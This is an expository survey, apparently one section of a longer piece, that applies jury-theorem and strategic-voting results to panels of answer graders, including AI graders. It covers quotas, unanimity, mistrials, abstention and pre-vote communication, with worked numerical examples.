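Conversely, if informative voting is an equilibrium under a quota of $k$, and single graders can sometimes change the verdict, then no other quota does better with informative votes. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove this by adding up the graders' incentive conditions. A grader who saw "correct" must not gain by voting "wrong", so accepting must be at least as good as rejecting, on average, over the patterns of signals in which exactly $k$ graders, including this one, saw "correct". Adding these conditions over all the graders counts each pattern $k$ times, once for every grader who saw "correct". Dividing by $k$ shows that accepting is at least as good as rejecting when the panel has exactly $k$ "correct" signals. A matching argument shows that rejecting is at least as good when it has $k-1$. To complete the proof, more "correct" signals must always make a correct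 answer more likely. This holds, even with unequal abilities, as long as each grader approves correct answers at least as often as wrong ones.

The sum can satisfy the condition even if one grader's own incentive does not, so the best quota may still fail to produce informative voting. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's example has two graders, an expert who is always right and an assistant who is slightly less accurate, and one state is a little more likely than the other. Suppose that 60% of answers are correct, the assistant is 90% accurate and the losses from both kinds of error are equal. The truthful panel is right 96% of the time if one approval is enough and 94% of the time if both graders must approve, so requiring one approval is the best quota. But the assistant can raise the panel's accuracy to 100% by voting "wrong" on every answer, because the expert's vote then decides every case.

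In both examples, the weaker graders can raise the panel's accuracy by departing from informative voting. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that checking the least competent members is enough to tell whether informative voting is an equilibrium under a quota. A grader counts as less competent than a colleague if they are less accurate in at least one state and no more accurate in the other. Some pairs can't be ranked this way, and comparing the sums of their two accuracies can point to the wrong grader. Suppose that two-thirds of answers are correct and that graders A and B must both approve an answer for it to pass. A recognises every correct answer and two-thirds of the wrong ones, while B recognises three-quarters of the correct answers and every wrong one. B has the higher total but is the one who should depart from informative voting, because the panel's accuracy rises from 83% to 89% if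 B approves everything.

Symmetry is enough to make truthful voting an equilibrium, even when neither the weights nor the quota reflect the graders' ability. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove this for graders who differ in ability by any amount, assuming that the prior is even, the losses are equal, each grader is as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones, and the rule treats the two verdicts alike. If a grader is pivotal for some pattern of the others' votes, they are also pivotal when all those votes are reversed, and the reversed pattern is equally likely in the opposite state. Being pivotal therefore carries no information about which verdict is right. This holds even if the prior is uneven, so with equal losses and simple majority in an odd panel, truthful voting requires only that the prior lie between $1-p$ and $p$, where $p$ is the accuracy of the least accurate grader.

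Their five-member example satisfies that requirement. Two members are 65% accurate, three are 80% accurate, and the prior is 60%. The best weighted rule gives the weaker members half a vote each, accepts when the total reaches two votes, and is right 90.2% of the time. Simple majority, the best quota, is right 89.0% of the time with truthful votes. Accuracy rises to 89.6% if the two weaker members cancel each other out, so no voting strategy under a quota matches the weighted rule. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also prove that the quota that is best for truthful votes remains best when some or all of the graders jointly choose the most useful strategies. Whoever sets the quota therefore doesn't need to know whether the graders are strategic.

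### Changing the incentives under majority rule

If a panel has to keep simple majority, or its members differ too much for any quota to satisfy all of them, one way to secure truthful voting is to let a randomly drawn vote decide. A vote then matters only if it is drawn, and the draw reveals nothing about the answer. Laslier and Weibull point out that truthful voting is then each grader's best strategy whatever the others do, provided that each would follow their own signal if deciding alone. However, the panel is no more accurate than a single grader, which means 75% for the lenient graders.

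*An Incentive‐Compatible Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Laslier and Weibull, 2013) shows that the panel can recover most of this loss by using the lottery only occasionally. After everyone has voted, there is a small probability that one randomly drawn vote decides the verdict, and otherwise the majority decides. Truthful voting is then the only equilibrium, and the panel's error rate still goes to zero as the panel grows. For instance, the lottery rules out the equilibrium in which everyone approves everything, because a lone objection now has some chance of deciding the verdict. A better quota also makes truthful voting an equilibrium, but it leaves the useless equilibria in place.

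In the example of the member who weighs one error 2.05 times as heavily as the other, using the lottery in 3.6% of cases is enough to make truthful voting an equilibrium. But that example misses the quota test by only a fraction of a percentage point. The lenient graders miss it by more, and their panel would have to use the lottery in 15% of cases with three graders, 49% with five and 62% with nine. The panel of nine would then be right about 80% of the time, compared with 96% under a quota of seven. The necessary probability eventually falls as the panel grows, but it is still 13% with 201 graders. The lottery therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when majority rule is nearly the right rule or the panel is very large, but it reduces accuracy a lot in a small panel of biased graders.

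In large panels, a small preference for honesty can replace the lottery. Laslier and Weibull's proof holds even if the benefit from honesty shrinks as the panel grows, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If the benefit comes from a reputation for being right, the grader's signal must also outweigh the prior. A chemistry grader who saw "wrong" would be right 79% of the time by voting "correct", so a reward for individual accuracy would encourage that grader to approve everything.

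### Graded confidence and uncertain accuracy

So far each grader has seen one of two signals, but real graders can be nearly certain, fairly confident or undecided. A sincere grader then votes "correct" if their confidence reaches the acceptance threshold. With two signals, sincere voting can be an equilibrium for a range of thresholds because there is a gap between $c_{k-1}$ and $c_k$. That gap disappears when confidence is continuous. Some graders will be exactly at the threshold, and the slightest information from a split will change their vote, so sincere voting is an equilibrium only if being pivotal carries no information.

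Suppose nine graders each give an answer a score. Scores are normally distributed, and the average for correct answers is one standard deviation above the average for wrong ones. If each grader reported only which average the score was closer to, they would be 69% accurate on both correct and wrong answers. With equal losses, they would then vote truthfully under majority rule for any prior between 31% and 69%. If they instead use the whole score and the prior is 60%, a sincere grader approves any answer that seems more likely correct than wrong, which includes 82% of correct answers and 46% of wrong ones. The ninth grader's vote matters only when the other eight split evenly, and an even split is strong evidence that the answer is wrong. The ninth grader should therefore approve only if the prior and their own score make them at least 88% confident, rather than just over 50%.

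Theorists therefore model strategic voters with graded signals as using a cutoff. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) models a panel in which higher signals are stronger evidence for accepting. In a symmetric equilibrium, all graders use the same cutoff and vote to accept if their signal exceeds it. With a quota of $k$, the panel accepts if the $k$-th highest signal exceeds the cutoff, so the verdict is the one that the grader with that signal would choose after taking into account that their vote is pivotal.

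Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's result that the best quota is the same for truthful and strategic graders also fails when a grader can receive a third signal. In their example, two graders face an even prior and equal losses. One sees "correct" or "wrong" and errs on a third of correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones. The other is never mistaken but is unsure at the same rates. An answer that leaves this grader unsure is 57% likely to be correct, so the sincere vote is "correct". With sincere votes, the panel is right 80.2% of the time if both must approve and 78.1% if one approval is enough. But if one approval is enough, the unsure grader's vote changes the outcome only when the other votes "wrong", so the unsure grader should vote "wrong" too. This raises the panel's accuracy to 81.9%, which makes requiring only one approval the better quota when graders vote strategically.

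The quota test also assumes that the accuracies are known, and small errors in estimating them can change the result. If the three lenient graders recognised 65% of wrong answers instead of 60%, an answer with two approvals would be slightly more likely to be correct than wrong. Simple majority would then pass the test and unanimity would fail. Laslier and Weibull conjecture that their main conclusions would survive if each member's accuracies were independent draws from a distribution that isn't too spread out.

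Uncertainty that the graders share, by contrast, makes their signals correlated and can even restore truthful voting. Suppose that nine graders know they are either all lenient or all strict on a new type of problem, and consider the two equally likely. Lenient graders are right about 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and strict graders are right about 60% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. Assume also that the answer is equally likely to be correct or wrong, and that the two kinds of error are equally bad. If the graders knew they were lenient, a pivotal grader who saw "correct" would be only 4% confident that the answer was correct. If they don't know, an even split among the other eight could mean lenient graders facing a wrong answer or strict graders facing a correct one, and the same pivotal grader is 61% confident. Truthful voting is then an equilibrium under simple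 majority.

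## Does strategic voting make verdicts better or worse?

Graders who want the same outcome can always do at least as well by voting strategically as by voting truthfully, provided they settle on the right equilibrium. McLennan (1998) derived this from a simple property of common-interest games in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*. But graders can also settle on a much worse equilibrium, and under a badly chosen quota even the best equilibrium may be no more accurate than a single grader.

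### The best strategies form an equilibrium

A strategy specifies how likely a grader is to vote "correct" after each signal. Every combination of strategies, one for each grader, gives the panel some expected loss from its errors. At least one combination has the lowest possible expected loss, because the loss varies continuously with the voting probabilities, which all lie between 0 and 1. No grader can reduce the loss below this minimum by changing strategy alone. Because all the graders want to minimise the same loss, none of them would gain from such a change, so the combination is an equilibrium.

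Truthful voting by everyone is one of the available combinations of strategies, so the best equilibrium can't do worse than truthful voting. McLennan concludes that any jury theorem that holds for truthful voters with common preferences also holds in some equilibrium. For example, if a truthful panel's error rate falls to zero as the panel grows, so does the error rate in the best equilibrium. The proof doesn't require independent errors, equal ability or a simple majority rule.

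Under simple majority, the three lenient graders (accuracies 90% and 60%) reach 82.5% when one always votes "wrong" and the other two vote truthfully, and no other combination of strategies does better. Checking the non-random strategies is enough to confirm this, because a grader who randomises gives the panel an average of the accuracies it would have under that grader's non-random strategies, which can't exceed the best of them.

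### Identical graders

An equilibrium in which one grader behaves differently is hard to reach if the graders are interchangeable. If they are several runs of one language model with the same instructions, for instance, nothing obvious determines which run should always vote "wrong". McLennan's result also has a symmetric version, which says that if the graders are identical, the best strategy for all of them to share is an equilibrium.

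To prove this, let $u(\tau;\sigma)$ be the panel's expected payoff when one grader uses strategy $\tau$ and all the others use $\sigma$. Suppose $\sigma$ is the best shared strategy, but one grader could gain by switching to $\tau$. Now let all $n$ graders independently use $\tau$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and $\sigma$ otherwise. They still share a strategy, and the panel's expected payoff changes by

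$$n\varepsilon\,\bigl[u(\tau;\sigma)-u(\sigma;\sigma)\bigr]+\text{terms of order }\varepsilon^2.$$

The expression in brackets is positive because the lone switch was an improvement. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the remaining terms are too small to cancel it, so the mixture is a better shared strategy than $\sigma$. This contradicts the assumption that $\sigma$ was the best.

For the three lenient graders, let $x$ be the probability of voting "correct" after seeing "correct", and suppose they always vote "wrong" after seeing "wrong". Each approves a correct answer with probability $0.9x$ and a wrong one with probability $0.4x$. The panel's accuracy is then

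$$\tfrac12\left(1+1.95x^2-1.33x^3\right),$$

which is highest at $x=0.977$. Voting against a "correct" signal about 2% of the time raises the panel's accuracy from 81% to 81.05%. This is much less than the gain from having one grader always vote "wrong".

As panels grow, simple majority suits lenient graders less well, so the gains increase. The table gives the accuracy of panels of lenient graders.

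| Graders | Majority, truthful | Majority, best shared strategy | Majority, best equilibrium | Best quota, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.0% | 81.05% | 82.5% (one always votes "wrong") | 83.3% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 84.9% | 88.4% (one always votes "wrong") | 91.6% |
| 9 | 86.6% | 90.3% | 93.9% (two always vote "wrong") | 96.1% |

In all three panels, choosing the best quota improves verdicts more than any voting strategy can under simple majority. A grader who votes against a signal discards its information, whereas a higher quota lets the panel use every signal and require more of them to be favorable before it accepts.

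*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extends the symmetric result by proving that a shared strategy is an equilibrium even if it is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change to it would help. The proof above shows why, since it used only a small $\varepsilon$. The result matters for machine learning because gradient methods, which improve a strategy in small steps, search for local optima. If training finds a local optimum among shared strategies, no single member can gain by departing from it, however far.

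However, Emmons and colleagues also identify broad classes of games in which a locally optimal shared strategy that involves chance is unstable when several members change strategy at once. The three lenient graders are an example. When all three use $x=0.977$, one of them can switch to always voting "wrong" without affecting the panel's accuracy. The other two then do better by voting truthfully, which raises the panel's accuracy to 82.5%.

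### How strategy can rescue a large panel

A large panel of lenient graders loses almost no accuracy by voting truthfully, as long as most of them still recognise a wrong answer. But suppose graders recognise 90% of correct answers and only 40% of wrong ones. Six in ten then approve a typical wrong answer, so a large panel voting truthfully accepts nearly everything. If correct and wrong answers are equally likely, a majority vote of 101 such graders is right about 51% of the time, while a single grader would be right 65% of the time.

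Graders who see "correct" could instead vote that way only with probability $x$, while those who see "wrong" always vote "wrong". In a large panel, a correct answer then gets a majority if $0.9x$ is above one half, and a wrong answer fails to get one if $0.6x$ is below one half. Both conditions hold when $x$ is between 0.56 and 0.83, and accuracy then approaches 100% as the panel grows. In the best equilibrium in which all graders use the same strategy, $x$ is close to two-thirds in a large panel, so about 60% of graders approve a correct answer and 40% a wrong one. With $x$ at two-thirds, a panel of 101 graders is right about 98% of the time.

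Han and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, generalise this example to a model that also includes voters who don't care about the truth. In grading terms, some graders want every answer accepted, others want every answer rejected, and the rest want correct answers accepted and wrong ones rejected. Neither partisan group is large enough to dictate the verdict. Han and colleagues construct a successful strategy for the impartial graders in two steps. The graders start with a strategy that ignores their signals, voting "correct" with whatever probability makes the expected share of approvals equal the quota. They then raise that probability slightly after a "correct" signal and lower it slightly after a "wrong" one, in suitable proportions. If correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to look correct, this moves the expected share above the quota for correct answers and below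 it for wrong ones.

In one of their examples, 20% of voters always approve, 30% always reject, and the quota is 60%. The other half are impartial and fairly accurate, recognising 75% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. If they vote truthfully, only 57.5% of the panel approves a typical correct answer, so a large panel rejects nearly everything. The impartial graders can compensate for the surplus of partisans who always reject by voting "correct" 96% of the time when their own signal is "correct" and 48% of the time when it is "wrong". Approvals then rise to 62% for correct answers, which is above the quota, but only to 49% for wrong ones.

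Han and colleagues' main theorem is about strong equilibria, in which no individual or group can change strategies in a way that benefits at least one of its members and harms none. An exact strong equilibrium sometimes doesn't exist, so they allow such changes to be possible as long as no member gains more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. They prove that a panel's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows if and only if its strategies form a strong equilibrium with a tolerance that shrinks to zero, and that such strategies always exist.

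A large panel that still makes many errors cannot be in such an equilibrium, because its impartial members could all gain by jointly adopting the two-step strategy. Conversely, if the panel is almost always right, its impartial members have almost nothing to gain. The two groups of partisans can't both gain much, because their interests conflict, and neither can gain by itself, because its members already vote for the verdict they want.

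The theorem requires two possible verdicts and signals that are independent and equally informative given the state. All voters must know the prior, the accuracies and the proportions of partisans, and partisans must always vote for their preferred verdict. Groups must be able to coordinate before their members see their signals, but nobody confers afterwards. The theorem describes what happens as panels grow without bound, so it does not guarantee a good verdict from a panel of five or nine. Under these conditions, strategic voting has a clear advantage over sincere voting, which approaches perfect accuracy only when it is itself such an equilibrium.

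### Unanimity

The best-known argument that strategic voting can harm verdicts is in Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that strategic jurors undermine the unanimity rule for convictions, which is commonly defended as a protection for innocent defendants. The grading equivalent is a panel that accepts an answer only if every grader approves it, in the hope that wrong answers will almost never pass.

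Suppose twelve graders are each 80% accurate on both correct and wrong answers, the prior is even, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If approval must be unanimous, a grader's vote matters only when the other eleven have approved. If those eleven vote truthfully, a grader whose own signal is "wrong" has one signal against the answer and eleven for it. One signal on each side cancels out and each of the remaining ten multiplies the odds by four, so the odds that the answer is correct are about a million to one, and the grader should approve it.

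If all twelve reasoned this way and approved everything, approvals would carry no information, and a grader who saw "wrong" would do better to object. Gitmez (2017), in *Recitation 2 Notes*, a set of course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives the equilibrium between these extremes. Graders who see "correct" always approve, and those who see "wrong" approve with some probability $y$ that leaves them indifferent between the two votes. With $n$ graders of accuracy $p$, each approves correct and wrong answers with probabilities

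$$g_C=p+(1-p)y,\qquad g_W=(1-p)+py.$$

Given an even prior, a grader who saw "wrong" is indifferent when the odds that the answer is correct, given that the other $n-1$ have approved, equal the odds at the acceptance threshold $t$:

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left(\frac{g_C}{g_W}\right)^{n-1}=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Solving for $y$ gives

$$y=\frac{p-(1-p)R}{pR-(1-p)},\qquad R=\left[\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}\right]^{1/(n-1)}.$$

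For the twelve graders, $R$ is the eleventh root of 4, or 1.134, and $y$ is 0.81. Each grader therefore approves 96.2% of correct answers and 84.8% of wrong ones. Raising these figures to the twelfth power gives the panel's acceptance rates.

| Quota and votes | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, truthful | 4 in a billion | 93% | 53% |
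| Unanimity, strategic | 14% | 37% | 74.5% |
| Seven of twelve, truthful | 0.4% | 2% | 98.8% |

Strategic voting improves the unanimous panel by the graders' own standard, as McLennan's result implies the best shared strategy must. The truthful panel accepts almost no wrong answers only because it accepts almost nothing. The poor results come mainly from requiring unanimity. When seven approvals are enough, truthful voting is an equilibrium, and the panel wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects far fewer answers than the strategic panel does under unanimity. Even the best equilibrium under unanimity is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than one grader working alone. The panel can reach that accuracy if eleven graders approve everything and leave the decision to the twelfth.

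Strategic voting can still harm whoever chose the rule. McLennan's guarantee is based on how bad the graders consider each of the two errors, and a developer may require unanimity because it considers wrong acceptances worse than the graders do. In this example, a developer who considers accepting a wrong answer more than about four times as bad as rejecting a correct one would prefer the truthful panel. If the graders considered accepting a wrong answer nine times as bad, they would object more often, accepting only 0.7% of wrong answers but rejecting 65% of correct ones.

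Adding graders doesn't solve the problem under unanimity. As the panel grows, each grader who sees "wrong" becomes more willing to approve, and the share of wrong answers accepted approaches

$$\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\right]^{p/(2p-1)}.$$

With 80% accuracy and equal losses this is 16%, slightly more than with twelve graders, and the panel still rejects 37% of correct answers.

Any fixed quota short of unanimity avoids this in a large enough panel. Gitmez explains that if graders who see "wrong" are indifferent between approving and rejecting in equilibrium, the quota must lie between the shares of graders who approve correct and wrong answers. Otherwise, being pivotal in a large panel would be overwhelming evidence about whether the answer was correct, and those graders would not be indifferent. If a large panel of 80%-accurate graders needs 90% approval, for example, truthful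 voting fails because only 80% approve a typical correct answer. In the strategic equilibrium, graders approve 77% of the answers that look wrong to them, which raises approvals to 95% for correct answers and 82% for wrong ones. The quota lies between these shares, so the panel is nearly always right. This cannot happen under unanimity because no share of approvals can exceed 100%.

Unanimity can work well, though, if graders sometimes find conclusive evidence of an error. According to Di Tillio and colleagues, a large panel that requires unanimous approval can reach the right verdict only if some signals are arbitrarily strong evidence against approving. A "wrong" signal from an 80%-accurate grader only divides the odds that the answer is correct by four, so eleven approvals easily outweigh it. But a grader who finds a counterexample to a claimed proof should object however many colleagues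 approved. Suppose twelve graders never object to a correct answer but each finds the flaw in only 20% of wrong ones. Under unanimity, truthful voting is an equilibrium, and the panel accepts every correct answer and rejects 93% of wrong ones.

### Mistrials

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a single vote to acquit produces an acquittal. But according to Povilonis (2026), *Nonunanimous Acquittals*, 49 American states require a unanimous jury to acquit as well as to convict in serious criminal cases. If the jurors can't agree, the jury is hung, the judge declares a mistrial, and the government may retry the defendant. The exception is Oregon, where ten of twelve votes are enough to acquit.

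Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) argues that this difference can restore truthful voting. It examines two additions to the earlier models, the possibility of a mistrial and limited communication among jurors (covered in the next section). For each, it identifies general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. In those equilibria, unanimity produces fewer errors and higher expected utility than any other voting rule.

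A calculation with the same twelve graders shows how mistrials can have this effect. Suppose both verdicts require unanimity, and a new panel regrades the answer if the first disagrees. If the other eleven vote truthfully, a grader who saw "wrong" can now affect the outcome in two situations. Voting "correct" produces an acceptance instead of a hung panel if the other eleven all approve, and a hung panel instead of a rejection if they all object. In both situations the eleven are almost certainly right. But to a grader who saw "wrong", eleven objections are four times as likely as eleven approvals, so voting "correct" is four times as likely to prevent a right verdict as to complete one. If a hung panel is equally bad for correct and wrong answers, the grader should vote truthfully.

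This accuracy requires many panels when graders don't confer. A truthful panel of twelve hangs 93% of the time, so it takes about fifteen panels on average to reach a verdict. That verdict is wrong only about once in 17 million cases. Real jurors deliberate, so these figures are little help in estimating how often juries hang. Povilonis cites an estimate, more than two decades old, of about 8,000 hung criminal juries a year in the United States.

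Retrials create a further difficulty if the new jurors know about the earlier trials. Kojima and Takagi (2010), in *A theory of hung juries and informative voting*, show that informative voting then can't be an equilibrium under any voting rule unless jurors are equally accurate in both states. When the accuracies differ, a hung jury is evidence about the right verdict. Three lenient graders who vote truthfully fail to agree on 27% of correct answers but on 72% of wrong ones, so each hung panel multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.375. If an answer was equally likely to be correct or wrong at the start, then after three hung panels it would be more likely wrong even if all three graders on the fourth panel saw "correct". Those graders would have no reason to vote as their signals indicate. Coughlan's defence therefore covers the 80%-accurate graders, but not the lenient ones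 if they know that earlier panels hung.

### Bad equilibria and the need to coordinate

McLennan's result guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that graders will reach it. Under simple majority, they may end up in the useless equilibrium where everyone approves everything. Under unanimity, the twelve graders have a useless equilibrium where everyone rejects everything, since one approval can't change a verdict that requires twelve.

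Graders who learn gradually may find it hard to leave such an equilibrium. Suppose nine lenient graders approve everything, and each then begins to vote "wrong" on a tenth of the answers that look wrong to it. Each would object to 6% of wrong answers, but the panel would reject an answer only if at least five graders objected to it, which would happen for about 8 wrong answers in 100,000. This improvement is so small that a training process based on the panel's verdicts could easily miss it.

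Theorists often respond by arguing that voters will choose the more natural equilibrium. Han and colleagues object that it is often unclear which equilibrium is more natural, and that voters may disagree even when one is more natural. Their theorem instead excludes the useless equilibria by assuming that groups can coordinate. If everyone approves everything, the impartial graders can agree on a better strategy, so approving everything is not a strong equilibrium. But a panel whose members can't make such an agreement could keep approving everything indefinitely.

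Graders also need to coordinate to reach a good equilibrium in which they have different roles. The three lenient graders might all know that exactly one of them should always vote "wrong" but not which one. If each took that role with probability one third, the panel would be right only 73.6% of the time, less often than a single lenient grader. Sometimes nobody would take the role, and sometimes two or three would, which would make the panel reject everything.

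The same problem arises when graders work out their best vote assuming that everyone else is truthful. In a majority panel of nine lenient graders, each would conclude that they should always vote "wrong". The table shows the panel's accuracy if some of them do so and the rest vote truthfully.

| Graders who always vote "wrong" | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% |
| 1 | 91.1% |
| 2 | 93.9% |
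| 3 | 92.2% |
| 4 | 79.0% |
| 5 or more | 50.0% |

The first two strategic graders improve the verdicts, while the third makes them slightly worse. With a fourth, the panel is less accurate than if everyone had voted truthfully. With a fifth, the panel can no longer accept anything.

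## What changes when graders can abstain, confer, vote in turn or must work for their information?

The nine lenient graders damage their panel because each has to vote "correct" or "wrong" without knowing how the others are voting. On many real panels, graders can answer "unsure", talk before voting, or see the votes already cast. Real graders also have to spend effort examining an answer, whereas in the models so far they receive their signals without any effort.

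### Abstaining

People often abstain even when voting would take almost no effort. In the 1994 elections in Illinois, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment that came first on the same ballot. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) explains such abstention by differences in what voters know.

Their introductory example applies equally well to grading. An AI system is right 90% of the time. At least one grader knows for certain whether the answer is correct, and the rest know only the system's record. If the uninformed graders all vote "correct" based on that record, one uninformed vote can change the verdict only if somebody else has voted "wrong". Only informed graders do that, and only when the answer is wrong, so the uninformed grader should vote "wrong" too. But if all the uninformed graders vote "wrong",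 then by the same reasoning each of them should vote "correct". Abstaining solves the problem because it leaves the decision to the graders who know.

In a panel of three with one informed grader, the verdict is right 90% of the time if both uninformed graders approve everything. If each tosses a coin instead, their votes cancel out half the time, and the panel is right 75% of the time. If both abstain, the panel is always right. They would do equally well if one always approved and the other always objected, but unlike abstaining, that requires them to agree on who does which.

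Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general model adds partisans, who want one verdict whatever the truth, and makes the number of voters random. The candidate with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties. They prove that whenever an uninformed impartial voter would be indifferent between the two candidates, that voter strictly prefers to abstain. All informed impartial voters choose the right candidate, so the right candidate is more likely to lead by one vote than to trail by one. An uninformed vote is therefore more likely to turn a correct one-vote win into a tie than an incorrect one. The name "swing voter's curse" refers to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Fey and Kim (2000) found an error in the published proof and supplied a correct one in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, a comment on the article, so the result stands.

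Uninformed voters do not always abstain in this model. If one group of partisans is larger than the other, some of the uninformed vote for the weaker side until the two sides balance, and the rest abstain. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's numerical illustration, put in grading terms, 36% of graders always object, 28% always approve and 36% are impartial. One in ten of the impartial graders knows the truth. About a quarter of the uninformed impartial graders vote "correct", which offsets the partisans' eight-point difference. The rest, about 24% of the panel, abstain, and the few informed graders decide the verdict. As the electorate grows, the result almost always matches the one that fully informed voters would have chosen. If one group of partisans makes up more than half the electorate, its side wins regardless.

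Graders usually have some information but can still be wrong. Suppose that three graders are each 80% accurate and six are each 55% accurate, whether the answer they are grading is correct or wrong. Suppose also that correct and wrong answers are equally likely and that both kinds of error are equally bad. If all nine graders vote truthfully, the panel is right 80.6% of the time, but this rises to 89.6% if the six weaker graders abstain.

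A weaker grader who joins the other three reduces the panel's accuracy to 83.6%. The fourth vote affects the outcome only if the three split two to one and the newcomer sides with the minority, which produces a tie. The majority in such splits is right 80% of the time, so the extra vote helps only if the newcomer is more than 80% accurate.

The weaker graders still have to coordinate on abstaining. If all nine graders are voting, no weaker grader gains by abstaining alone, because their vote matters only when the other eight are tied, and a 55% signal is better than a coin toss. This bad equilibrium depends on everyone knowing that the number of voters is odd. It can't arise in a model where the number is random, because each grader must then consider one-vote leads as well as ties.

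*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) analyses voters with every level of accuracy from 50% to 100%. Each voter knows their own accuracy and the distribution of everyone else's. Let $P$ be the chance that a vote for the right verdict changes the outcome, and $\tilde P$ the chance that a vote for the wrong verdict does. Since each voter is equally accurate in both states and the prior is even, a voter of accuracy $q$ gains by voting if $qP$ exceeds $(1-q)\tilde P$. The right verdict is more likely to lead by one vote than to trail by one, so $\tilde P$ is larger than $P$. In equilibrium, voters abstain if their accuracy is below a cutoff $T$ and otherwise follow their signals.

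One might expect that in a very large electorate everybody but the greatest experts would abstain. McMurray shows that moderately accurate voters keep voting. If $\bar q$ is the average accuracy of those who vote, the cutoff in a large electorate satisfies

$$\frac{T}{1-T}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar q}{1-\bar q}}.$$

The least accurate voter's odds of being right are therefore the square root of the average voter's odds. If those who vote are right 80% of the time on average, their odds are 4 to 1, so a grader needs odds of 2 to 1, or 67% accuracy, to join them. Experts make it very unlikely that a vote will be pivotal, but when one is, an unusually large number of experts must have been wrong. In a large electorate, whether a side leads or trails by one vote is also only weak evidence of which side is right.

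If accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the cutoff for voting is 71%, and 59% of the electorate votes. If everyone's accuracy lies between 50% and 51%, the cutoff is about 50.3%, and 56% vote. If all are equally accurate, everybody votes, as Condorcet assumed. Whether a grader should vote therefore depends on how accurate they are compared with the rest of the panel, so a grader with 60% accuracy may be right to vote on one panel and abstain on another.

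McMurray proves that the equilibrium level of participation is also the best one when every vote counts equally. Compulsory voting is less accurate because it discards the information in a voter's decision to take part. Abstention also loses information, because the panel never receives the weaker signals, which the weighted rules described earlier would give a small weight. When a developer knows each grader's accuracy, weighting votes is at least as good as letting graders abstain. Abstention is more useful when only the graders know how confident they are in a particular case.

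McMurray also discusses work by Krishna and Morgan on voters who are alike but recognise one state better than the other, as lenient graders do. In their model, voters who receive the less informative signal sometimes abstain. If they had to vote, they would sometimes ignore their signal.

People also abstain because voting takes time or effort. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) assumes that people who vote support the alternative they privately favour, but that they vote only if the effort is below their estimate of the chance of being pivotal. This removes the swing voter's curse, because nobody infers anything about the right verdict from being pivotal. Accurate estimates of that chance shrink towards zero as the electorate grows, and eventually only people for whom voting takes practically no effort vote. The side with more such people wins, even if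 most of the population favours the other side.

However, turnout can remain substantial if voters believe that their votes matter in any race they expect to be close, no matter how many others vote. Voters who find voting more burdensome then abstain when they expect a clear lead and return when they expect a tie, so the equilibria lie close to a tie. Meir and Ghalme find that the majority's preferred alternative almost surely wins in some of these equilibria, while in others the two alternatives are equally likely to win however large the electorate is. Condorcet's theorem can therefore fail because of who chooses to vote, even if every vote is truthful.

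### Conferring

Jurors usually talk before they vote, but Timothy Feddersen cautions in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that his analysis of unanimous verdicts leaves out deliberation. Coughlan added deliberation as a straw vote, and David Austen-Smith and Feddersen later studied debate before voting in a similar way.

In Coughlan's procedure, all graders report their signals at the same time, learn the totals, and then cast binding votes. Graders can lie in their reports, but those with a common interest have no reason to. A report matters only if it moves the total across the point at which the group's decision would change, and these graders all agree where that point should be.

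Suppose the three lenient graders (accuracies 90% and 60%, even prior, equal losses) report their signals to each other before a simple majority vote. An answer with two "correct" signals is 46% likely to be correct, and one with three is 92% likely. After honest reports, all three graders therefore vote "correct" if everyone saw "correct", and otherwise all vote "wrong". A grader's report can change the verdict only if both others reported "correct". In that case, a grader who saw "correct" wants the panel to accept the answer, and a grader who saw "wrong" wants the panel to reject it, so a grader with either signal reports honestly.

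The panel is then right 83.25% of the time, the same as with truthful votes under unanimity, and better than any equilibrium of the direct majority vote. The formal quota no longer matters, because the graders apply the best quota to the reports and then vote alike. The twelve 80%-accurate graders benefit even more. Under unanimity, they are right 74.5% of the time when they vote strategically without communicating, and 98.8% of the time when they pool their signals first.

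Moderate differences in how graders weigh the two errors can make them lie. Laslier and Weibull prove that, under simple majority, everyone can report truthfully in equilibrium only if all graders would require the same number of "correct" signals before accepting an answer. For a direct vote, that number must also equal the formal quota. A straw vote can therefore correct a badly chosen quota, but it can't make truthful reporting an equilibrium when graders disagree about how much evidence is enough.

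Suppose two of the lenient graders regard rejecting a correct answer as one and a half times as bad as accepting a wrong one. They accept answers that are at least 40% likely to be correct, so two "correct" signals are enough for them. The third grader regards the errors as equally bad and wants three. If all three reported honestly, the first two would use their majority to accept any answer with two "correct" signals. The third grader's report could then change the outcome only when exactly one of the other two saw "correct". In that case the answer is at most 46% likely to be correct, so the third grader would report "wrong" even after seeing "correct".

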